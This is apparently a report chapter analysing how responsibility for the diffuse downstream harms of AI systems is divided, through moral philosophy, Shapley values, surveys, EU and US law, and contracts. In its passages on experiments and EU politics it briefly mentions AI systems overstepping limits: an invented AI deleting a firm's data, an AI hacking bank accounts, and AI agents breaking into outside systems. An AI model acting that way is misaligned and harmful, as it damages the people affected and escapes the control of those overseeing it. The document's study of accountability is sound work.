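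The table applies the tests to five cases. In each, the assessor works for the company that supplies the AI system. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Case | Severity | Reversibility | Causal share | Foreseeability | Ability to act | Count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost publisher traffic | High for some sites | Visits can return, closed outlets rarely do | Large for Google's summaries on searches that show them | Good | High, through layout, opt-outs and payment | Yes |
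| Higher phone prices | Moderate, worst for poorer buyers | Should ease as chipmakers expand | Large for all data centres, smaller for one company | Good, from chip orders | Low | Record it, but leave it to economic policy |
| Overloaded journals | Moderate | Backlogs can clear, tired reviewers may not return | Probably large together, small alone | Good for the direction | Partial, through usage data and common rules | Yes, jointly with other developers |
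| Coinciding rejections | High for people rejected everywhere | Hard after years out of work | Grows with market share | Partial, since future market share is unknown | High for the screening company, partial for the model's developer | Yes, and again as use grows |
| Unfixed software flaws | Potentially high, though known attacks are few | Maintainers can fix flaws but can't undo a break-in | Large for a developer's own reports, smaller for all reports | Good by early 2026 | High, through pace and suggested fixes | Yes |

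Overloaded journals are the clearest example of why the choice of test matters. If each developer compares itself only with its rivals, all of them can pass. If they consider their joint effect, the problem deserves attention even though no developer can solve it alone. Großmann suggests that developers and institutions coordinate directly when AI agents begin to overwhelm a public submission system.

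The rating for coinciding rejections is the least certain, because the best data record a screening company's recommendations rather than who was hired. Phone prices could move into the main assessment if an AI company bought up memory chips to keep them from its rivals, or if many people could no longer afford a phone they needed for banking or emergency calls.

On current evidence, none of the five cases belongs on the short list of effects that can block a model's release. Some could still lead a company to change how it releases a product, for example by sending flaw reports more slowly or offering publishers an opt-out first.

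### Benefits need the same tests

Some benefits, such as browser patches and legal settlements for people without lawyers, can be large and lasting. An assessment that left them out would make many releases look worse than they are.

The test for causal share should apply to benefits as well as harms. In the journal example, suppose each of the five developers provides 20 units of benefit by helping with papers and causes eight units of harm by adding to the overload. If one developer stopped helping, nine in ten of its users would switch to another, so only two units of benefit and 0.8 units of harm would disappear. The ratio of benefit to harm is 2.5 to 1 whether both are counted in full or at the margin. A developer that counts its full 20 units of benefit but only its marginal 0.8 units of harm gets a ratio of 25 to 1.

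An assessment should treat gains and losses that work through prices the same way. If it leaves out the higher prices that phone buyers pay, it should also leave out the extra profits that memory makers earn. If a better cover letter wins one applicant a job that another would have had, the first applicant's gain is not a benefit to society unless that applicant is a better match for the job.

Even a consistent total can hide who gains and who loses. For example, readers save time with a summary while a publisher loses income, and the readers don't compensate the publisher. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety decisions with high uncertainty, partly because it struggles with public goods and with harms that can't be quantified. The paper mentions an alternative from climate and disaster planning called robust decision making,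 in which planners test each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. An AI company could use this method to compare an immediate release, a staged release and a release with an opt-out for publishers. The company could then choose the option with acceptable results for both readers and publishers in most of those futures, even if another option has a slightly better average.

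## Who is responsible for a harm to which many contributed?

Suppose the agency swamped by a million public comments got them all through one campaign company's app, which drafts comments with another company's AI model. The staff missed one resident's sound objection. Each supporter's comment took the staff only two minutes to read, the app company sent only what its supporters had approved, and the model's developer supplied a tool that writes good letters. The supporters and both companies contributed to the harm, but none did anything obviously wrong.

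The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials shape a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson rejected the usual answers, which blame either whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. He instead asked whether each person helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

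In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computers, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it (recounted in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, 2022).

AI supply chains add a further difficulty because components from several companies can cause harm together, as with the workplace chatbot that turned a passing remark into a formal report. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI agents also rely on tools from companies that may be neither the model's developer nor the provider of the finished system. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine kinds of condition under which nobody is accountable for an AI outcome, such as when responsibility is spread so thinly within an organisation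 that no individual has to answer for the outcome.

Specific people can often still be held responsible for their own faults. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, notes that investigators may find nobody who caused "the environmental harm" from an oil spill, but they can often find who skipped a safety precaution. Managers can't always plead ignorance, because some faults are so common that any competent manager should expect them. In the agency's case, somebody at the app company decided to send every comment separately, even though nobody caused "the failure of the consultation". Thompson accepts that the harm can still be greater than all the individual faults added together.

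### Blame, repair and prevention

Someone can be "responsible" for a harm in at least three senses. They may be to blame for it, have a duty to repair it, or have a duty to prevent it from happening again. Suppose a driver's brakes fail just after a garage has passed them as safe, and the car knocks down a wall. The driver isn't to blame but may still have to pay for the wall, and only the garage can improve its checks.

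Repair can mean fixing the system or compensating the people it harmed. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) distinguishes these and treats recourse as a separate response to harms from AI supply chains.

Thompson's 2014 paper focuses mainly on prevention. He proposes that after a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from faults in the organisation's design, then name particular people to oversee that design. If those people neglect the job and another failure follows, it will be clear whom to blame. He admits that this responds to the problem of many hands by involving more people, but their duties would be clear. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals and for blaming a "failure of imagination", which gave reformers little idea of which jobs to change.

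### Five principles and one flooded agency

Writers on responsibility use several principles to divide these duties:

- *Control.* Whoever can change the outcome should act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) combines control with each party's contribution, knowledge and capacity to prevent harm. One weakness is that a company can give up control on purpose, for example by letting anyone download its model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) accordingly suggests that policymakers look at how a system is released when they assign duties.
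- *Knowledge.* Whoever could see the harm coming should act. On its own, this rewards companies that avoid finding out, so it has to include what they should have known.
- *Benefit.* Whoever gained from the activity should bear its costs, even if they did nothing wrong. Edward Page has defended this principle for climate change, where some countries grew rich on other countries' emissions as well as their own. It can also put costs on people who gained very little or had no choice.
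- *Ability to pay.* Whoever can best afford the cost should bear it. Henry Shue has defended this as one of several principles for climate change. Taken alone, it ignores who caused the harm.
- *Least-cost avoidance.* Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply should bear its cost, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The cheapest avoider may be the victim.

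Least-cost avoidance is the easiest approach to illustrate with numbers. Reading a million comments at two minutes each takes about 33,000 hours, which costs $2 million at $60 an hour. Suppose that for $50,000 the app company could group the comments by argument and send one file for each argument, with the senders' names attached, and that the agency could build its own sorting tool for $300,000. If every supporter instead spent five minutes checking whether someone had already made their argument, that would take about 83,000 hours, more time than it would save. A refusal by the developer would achieve little, since supporters could switch to another model. On these invented figures, the app company should act because its solution costs the least.

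The table applies all five principles to the case.

| Principle | Developer | App company | Supporter | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Partial, since people can switch models | High, over the number and format of comments | Own comment only | Over its own sorting, but it can't refuse comments |
| Knowledge | Volume of drafts, if it hosts the model | Total sent and the agency's name | Rarely knows the total | Knows the load, but only once it arrives |
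| Benefit | Fees for drafting | Fees and supporters' contact details | A say in the decision | Useful arguments, if staff find them |
| Ability to pay | Probably the greatest | Varies | Little each | A fixed public budget |
| Least-cost avoidance | Poor candidate | Cheapest | Very costly | Second cheapest |

The principles conflict less when we apply them to each of the three duties separately. Control, knowledge and least cost all suggest that the app company should prevent the next flood. The claim for repair is also stronger against the app company than against the developer, because the app company profited from this campaign and could easily have avoided the problem. The developer's larger budget alone is a weak reason to make it pay. The agency still owes the resident a proper reading of the objection, since nobody else can reopen the consultation.

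Nobody in this version deserves much blame. The app company would deserve more if it had invented some of the senders or ignored a request to group the comments, and the agency would deserve more if it had a working sorting tool and didn't use it. If the agency could build such a tool for $20,000, least-cost avoidance would make it responsible for its own overload. One way to avoid that result is to have the agency build the tool and charge the app company for it.

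### Young's duty without guilt

The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that some harms call for duties that don't depend on fault. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses the example of clothes made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney alone dealt with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A shopper who buys a shirt helps keep this system going, but nobody can trace a particular purchase to a particular factory hazard, such as a blocked fire exit.

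Young calls the ordinary way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It looks for someone whose voluntary, informed act caused the harm, and she keeps it for factory bosses who break the law. She adds a *social connection model*, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process has a duty to help change it. It differs from the liability model in five ways:

1. Finding one party guilty does not excuse the others.
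2. It questions conditions that people accept as normal, such as high unemployment that leaves workers with little choice, instead of looking only for departures from them.
3. It looks mainly to the future.
4. Everyone involved shares the responsibility, because nobody can isolate each person's part in the outcome.
5. People can meet the responsibility only by acting together.

Victims share the duty. Factory workers, for example, know the conditions best and have the most to gain from changing them, though they may need outside support to organise safely.

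In the agency's case, everyone involved could help, though no one step would do much alone. Supporters need not feel guilty about their comments, but they could back a consultation in which the agency counts arguments instead of letters. The app company could agree on a common format with its rivals. The developer could share figures on how many comments people draft with its model, which the agency could use to redesign the process.

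Young (2005) treats power over the process as a reason to expect more from some people than from others, but does not say in detail how to divide the duty. In a fuller version of the essay, Young (2006) suggests that people consider their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act as a group. By these criteria, the two companies should do more than any one supporter.

*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down guilt where guilt is deserved, as with Americans who voted in 2004 to continue the Iraq war, and that she mistakes a familiar kind of responsibility for a new one. The first objection matters in practice because an app company that knows it is overwhelming an agency could excuse itself by claiming that everybody shares the problem. Young would answer that the liability model still applies to the company.

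The model may not fit every overloaded office either. Young defines structural injustice as a process that puts large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while benefiting others. A slow consultation probably doesn't meet that definition, but one that regularly excludes residents without lawyers or lobbyists comes closer.

### "It would have happened anyway"

The developer in the example could say that another company's model would have written the same comments. Derek Parfit examined this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his cases, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither would have done wrong, even though together they killed the victim. Tomlin (2022) uses the term "overdetermined harm" for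 cases where a group appears to harm someone but no individual act does.

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed, this group includes both shooters but not a passer-by who did nothing.

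Parfit also considered harms too small to notice. In his example, a thousand torturers each slightly increase the current on each of a thousand victims. Every victim ends in agony, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. He judged the torturers by what they do together.

Philosophers have disputed this answer in several ways:

- Jeff McMahan, quoted in the New Statesman, doubts that it settles the matter. He asks whether someone who inflicts the whole shock on one victim really does nothing worse than someone who adds an undetectable amount to a thousand.
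- Frank Jackson denies that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, make a mistake by looking only at the effects of each act. Ben Eggleston thinks Parfit was right to object to this, but that his reasons commit him to saying that merely taking part can matter morally, which conflicts with other things he says. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) sets out both replies and defends a reading of Parfit meant to avoid them.
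- Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that taking part can't be the whole explanation. A person first needs a reason to think that acting differently could do some good.
- Parfit changed his own mind. In a rough draft, Parfit (1988), *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

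Other consequentialists, including Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan, answer the excuse with probabilities. Suppose the agency hires a temporary reader for every 500 comments, for the 1,000 minutes it takes to read them. Only one comment in 500 leads to an extra hire, so the expected extra work per comment is 1,000 ÷ 500, or two minutes. A supporter therefore can't claim that a comment adds no work. Two minutes is a reasonable time to spend reading an honest opinion, though, so supporters have little to feel guilty about. The app company sends all million comments, so its contribution isn't small.

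The developer's excuse is harder to answer with probabilities. If every supporter would switch to another model, the expected effect of refusing is zero. But the developer seldom has good evidence that everyone would switch, just as a shooter can rarely be sure that the other will hit. If a tenth of supporters would give up instead, refusing would cut the flood by a tenth, but it would also silence some people who needed help.

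A developer that is sure its refusal would change nothing could still agree on a common rule with its rivals, as the five developers in the journal example could. It may also owe something toward repairing the harm. If two firms each release enough waste to poison a river, neither is excused from the clean-up just because the other's waste alone would have poisoned it.

Unlike the shooters and torturers in Parfit's cases, the supporters who write to the agency are exercising a right, so Young's approach fits them better than any theory of joint wrongdoing. Parfit's argument is more relevant to companies that know about the overload and could agree on a remedy.

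### Dividing a harm by Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula for dividing what a group produces among its members. Each member's share is the average of its *marginal contribution*, the amount the total rises when that member joins, over every order in which the group could form. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes several ways of using this formula to divide responsibility for an effect.

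Suppose a harm of 60 occurs if and only if one deployer uses a model from either of two interchangeable developers, A and B. Removing A changes nothing because B would supply the model, and vice versa. A test that removes one party at a time would therefore give each developer a share of zero.

The Shapley method lists the six orders in which the three could join and finds who completes the harm in each:

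| Order of joining | Who raises the harm from 0 to 60 |
|---|---|
| Deployer, A, B | A |
| Deployer, B, A | B |
| A, deployer, B | Deployer |
| A, B, deployer | Deployer |
| B, deployer, A | Deployer |
| B, A, deployer | Deployer |

The deployer completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 60 × 4/6, or 40. Each developer completes it in one, so each has a share of 10. The shares add up to 60, and neither developer can avoid its share by arguing that the other's contribution would have been enough.

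However, the result depends on how many developers there are. With n interchangeable developers, their combined share is 60 ÷ (n + 1). Five developers would have a combined share of 10, or 2 each, and the deployer's share would rise to 50. If A and B merged in the original example, the merged company's share would be 30 instead of their combined 20, even though neither had acted differently. It could reduce its share to 20 again by splitting in two.

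The shares also depend on which parties the formula includes. The flood harms the agency only because the agency accepts comments, so the formula can treat the agency as a fourth necessary party. The agency, though it is the victim, would then have a share of 25, the same as the deployer that sent the comments, and the developers would have 5 each.

The formula gives these results because it depends only on which combinations produce the harm. It leaves out what each party knew and intended, whether it had a right to act as it did, who profited and who can afford to pay. A deployer that had received three warnings would have the same share as one that had received none. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* notes that such a number may mean little by itself but can still be used to rank causes by importance. The agency would do best to use the calculation to check the claim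 that an interchangeable supplier contributed nothing, not to set what each party owes.

### How people assign responsibility

Members of the public often blame the AI system itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a firm's data. Each participant divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company running the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% put some fault on the AI in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

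One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell from 40% to 30%, even though the AI was its product. Its share would have risen to 55% if it had taken on the AI's fault, or to about 47% if the participant had scaled up the other three shares in proportion.

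Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. Only 26 (27%) moved more than proportional scaling would explain, which is the better measure of unfairness to victims and users. Whether even a proportional shift is unfair depends on whether the company should answer for everything its AI does, and the researchers take no position on that.

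Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran experiments with British and American participants about an AI that steals money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated separately, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the theft, so the ratings need not add up to 100. When the user had only asked the AI to make money, the AI's rating was 80 and the user's was 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user's rating was 82 and the AI's was 62.

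Adding a careless developer to the story lowered participants' scores for the user but barely changed those for the AI. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored a warning from its safety tests or had never run the tests. They seem to apply the stricter form of the knowledge principle, in which a company is responsible for what it should have found out.

In the survey of 272 AI experts by Saeri and colleagues, developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies such as regulators scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk. People affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts rated them among the most vulnerable. The survey defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a score of 5 doesn't show which of these an expert had in mind. The survey also provides little information about deployers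 such as the app company, whose part in a particular harm may be larger than the developer's.

AI practitioners tend to assign responsibility for harms to others in the supply chain. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who readily acknowledged possible harms but usually thought somebody else should deal with them. One compared his work to making equipment that makes pipes, which a customer might turn into gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of translation software, thought the client who deployed the service was responsible for any bias in it.

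For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Many described responsibility as spread too widely to assign to anyone, but the most common answer was to blame the data. Some developers disagreed strongly, including one who said his colleagues couldn't shut their eyes and blame bad results on bad data.

These interviews predate the rapid spread of AI agents, and the people who agree to be interviewed may not be typical. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of such research, found relatively few studies of supply chains. It describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which practitioners can't see the decisions other companies made before them. The experiments with the public all used a single harm with an identifiable victim, so they don't show how people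 would divide responsibility when an agency gradually falls behind.

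## How do law and contracts divide the duties?

Most of the moral principles suggest that the app company should prevent the next flood of comments, but hardly any law requires it to. Legislators mostly assign duties by a company's role in supplying a product, and courts look at what kind of loss somebody suffered. Both approaches work better for a faulty product that injures one person than for a million letters that are each harmless on their own.

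### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act calls a company a "provider" if it supplies a model or system under its own name. A firm that builds hiring software on somebody else's model is therefore the provider of that software. The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean an organisation that uses a finished system in its work, such as an employer using the hiring software. Many duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which are mainly safety parts of regulated products and systems for sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and education.

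The table follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Party | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep technical records for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, respect copyright opt-outs, publish a summary of the training content | Since August 2025 |
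| Developer of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Since August 2025 |
| Company that rebrands or substantially changes a high-risk system, or turns another system into one (Article 25) | Take on all the provider's duties for that system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, stop using it if it poses a risk, tell people when it helps decide about them | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
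| Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit checks or for life and health insurance (Article 27) | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | From December 2027 |

Developers who release a model openly and for free escape some of the Article 53 duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026) that the Commission sent some developers questions about their safety practices roughly three weeks later. He cited a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had received the questions.

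The later dates in the table come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. Rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by this October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

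The postponement has lasting effects because the rules mostly don't apply to older systems. If a company sells hiring software before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, private employers can keep using it without these duties. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The amendments also spell out the duties that a system's first provider has to a company that turns the system into a high-risk one. The first provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties don't apply if the first provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

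### Responsibility inside a developer

Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands was to name particular people to oversee an organisation's design. Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the voluntary EU code for general-purpose AI, does something close to this. Developers who sign it agree to assign four jobs:

- *Oversight.* A board committee or an independent body supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
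- *Ownership.* Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research, manage the risks it creates.
- *Support and monitoring.* Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks that work and may not also run research or products.
- *Assurance.* An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) turns the commitment into a checklist and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries.

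This arrangement should make it harder for a company to claim that nobody was in charge, but it covers only what the company treats as a systemic risk. Nobody at a developer has to be responsible for how many papers its chatbot adds to journals' queues, although the company could easily add that to an executive's job.

### An effect that nobody has to count

Suppose the three employers in the earlier hiring example, who each reject 20% of the same applicant pool, are private companies. Each buys screening software from a different supplier, but all three products run on one developer's model, so the companies reject the same people.

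All the companies could obey the AI Act in full and still not notice:

- The developer has to assess risks specific to the most advanced models. It can reasonably reply that much simpler software also rejects people unfairly, and it doesn't see who got the jobs.
- Each software company has to test and monitor its own product, which rejects an ordinary 20% of applicants.
- Each employer has to monitor its own use and tell applicants about the AI. Private employers are mostly exempt from the fundamental rights assessment, and a public employer's assessment would describe only its own hiring.

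An applicant who has been rejected three times can't tell whether the rejections had a common cause. A regulator could find out by comparing the three software companies' records, but the Act doesn't require anyone to do this routinely.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that disclosure duties don't solve the problem of fragmented responsibility, and that AI agents widen the gaps between what developers, system builders and deployers know. The hiring example supports the first point even without agents, because each company could pass its documents to the next and the overlap still wouldn't appear in any of the documents.

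Incident reports wouldn't reliably catch it either. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms, including breaches of fundamental rights law. The report should give the incident's start and end dates and the chain of events. These rules suit a single event, such as a security breach, much better than a pattern spread over thousands of decisions. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, criticise the Code for putting serious incidents ahead of the combined effects of biased outputs.

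### Frontier laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new model. Developers generally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours.

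The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The single-incident requirement excludes almost every effect in the earlier chapters. If AI-written submissions cost 10,000 institutions $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would have caused it.

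Federal policy has focused more on limiting state AI laws than on assigning duties. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. Federal laws, such as those on discrimination and competition, also apply to AI, but they weren't written to divide duties along an AI supply chain.

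### Why liability law reaches few downstream effects

Someone harmed by an AI system can also sue. In a negligence case, the claimant usually has to show that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. All three are difficult to show when the harm is a downstream effect.

Courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harm, meaning the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have expected. Foreseeability is probably the easiest obstacle for a claimant to overcome, and it gets easier as evidence accumulates. A developer could hardly claim today that it did not foresee people using chatbots to write to courts and agencies.

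The app company and a million supporters stand between the developer and the flooded agency, and all of them chose freely. Courts often treat another person's deliberate choice as breaking the chain of causation. An exception applies when the risk of that choice is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a guard leaves a warehouse unlocked and a thief walks in. Writing an honest letter is a lawful use of a chatbot, so it is hard to describe as a danger that a careful developer should have prevented.

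Pure economic loss is money lost without any injury to the claimant or damage to their property, and courts in many countries seldom compensate it in negligence cases. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1972), a contractor's workers cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal. It did not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

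A publisher's lost readers and an agency's extra staff hours are losses like the four batches. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic reason for caution about compensating such losses in 1931, when he warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". One cut cable can stop work at hundreds of businesses, and one popular AI model affects far more people. French courts are more willing to compensate these losses, so the result can depend on where the claimant sues.

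Legislators can override the rule. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let people claim profits lost because a spill had damaged natural resources, even if they didn't own those resources. Programmers who rely on public forums they don't own are in a similar position to fishing crews who rely on the sea. No legislature seems to have done the same for AI and shared knowledge sources. It would also be harder to prove how much one company's model contributed to a forum's decline than to trace oil to a tanker.

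### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable without being careless, so a claimant has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A company that supplies a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so the developer of an AI model used in a product could also be liable.

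The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a third party contributed to the damage, which partly solves the problem of intervening actors.

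But only individuals can claim, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, apart from the product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data not used for work

Under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. This rules out claims under the directive by the publisher, the journal and the phone buyer. It also rules out a claim by an applicant whom every employer's software rejects, unless the experience causes a medically recognised illness. Some of them may still have a claim under national law.

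Unfixed software flaws are the main exception. Suppose a hacker uses a flaw in the free program curl to break into a home camera and delete a family's photos. Poor security can make a product defective, so the family could claim against the camera's manufacturer. The volunteers who wrote curl would not be liable, because the directive exempts free software developed outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into its product can be liable for the flaw. Device makers therefore have a financial reason to help the maintainers, who receive more flaw reports than they can handle.

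### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a companion law in 2022 for claims based on fault. The law would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among governments (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

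Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving AI liability rules in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, though parts of it are not yet in force.

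Kokalari's reply doesn't answer the concern about compensation, because a fine under the AI Act goes to the public budget, not to the victim. But a revived directive would do little for most downstream effects. The old proposal would have made it easier to prove a claim that national law already allowed, which could have helped a rejected applicant with a discrimination case. It would not have allowed a journal to claim compensation for its reviewers' time.

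### Legal routes that might reach further

*Public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as using a road. Governments usually bring these cases, and a court can order the defendant to pay for cleaning up the problem. After a long California lawsuit over lead paint, manufacturers agreed to pay $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million order against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them.

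That objection is weaker against a developer that runs its model on its own servers and can change or stop it at any time. It is harder to decide whether a public consultation whose responses officials can actually read counts as a public right.

Social-media cases are the closest test of whether nuisance law can make a technology company pay for an institution's extra work, since US school districts say they bear the cost of apps that harm their students. Two verdicts against the companies in March 2026 do not show that it can, because they rested on other grounds. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, with the state's nuisance claim left for a judge. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards one young user.

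*Competition law* already covers some effects on markets, such as those of Google's use of publishers' pages. It can also apply to a supplier that many companies share. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would limit how RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, uses their private data. Competition law can't help a court or a journal, because nobody is using market power against them.

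*Discrimination law* may reach shared hiring software in the United States. Derek Mobley said he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday software. In 2024 a federal judge let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the software discriminates. Such a claim could bring together rejections that each employer sees separately, but it covers only people rejected because of a protected characteristic such as race or age.

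*Market-share liability* divides responsibility among interchangeable suppliers. From the 1940s to the early 1970s, many American women took a drug called DES during pregnancy, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. By then the daughters often couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed them to sue the main manufacturers together, each paying in proportion to its market share.

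This rule would prevent the five chatbot companies in the journal example from avoiding liability by blaming one another, since each would pay a fifth. However, many American courts have refused to extend it beyond DES or to adopt it at all. It also still requires an injury that the law compensates, and the journal has only lost time. The formula is therefore more likely to be useful for dividing the cost of a fund than for winning a lawsuit.

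### How contracts move the duties

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model and sometimes requires human review for sensitive uses. The deployer is responsible for following the policy, which makes sense because the deployer knows what its product does. But a policy can reduce the developer's legal duties. If a developer bans customers from turning its general chatbot into hiring software, and one does so anyway, Article 25 of the AI Act does not require the developer to hand over its documentation. Where a company knowingly supplies a model for a high-risk system, the Act still requires a written agreement on the information and help the company will provide.

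Terms of service limit what the developer owes its customer, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Since 2023, several large developers have offered business customers an *indemnity*, a promise to cover their legal costs and damages, for copyright claims over a model's output. In return, business customers commonly indemnify the developer against claims that arise from the customers' own products. Banks can also assign losses by contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client.

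Suppose the app company has $500,000 in assets and has promised to cover claims against its developer, and a new law lets the flooded agency recover its $2 million reading cost from either company. The agency could get at most $500,000 from the app company but the full $2 million from the developer, which could then recover only $500,000 from the app company. That indemnity affects how the two companies split the cost, but it doesn't reduce the agency's rights, because the agency never signed it.

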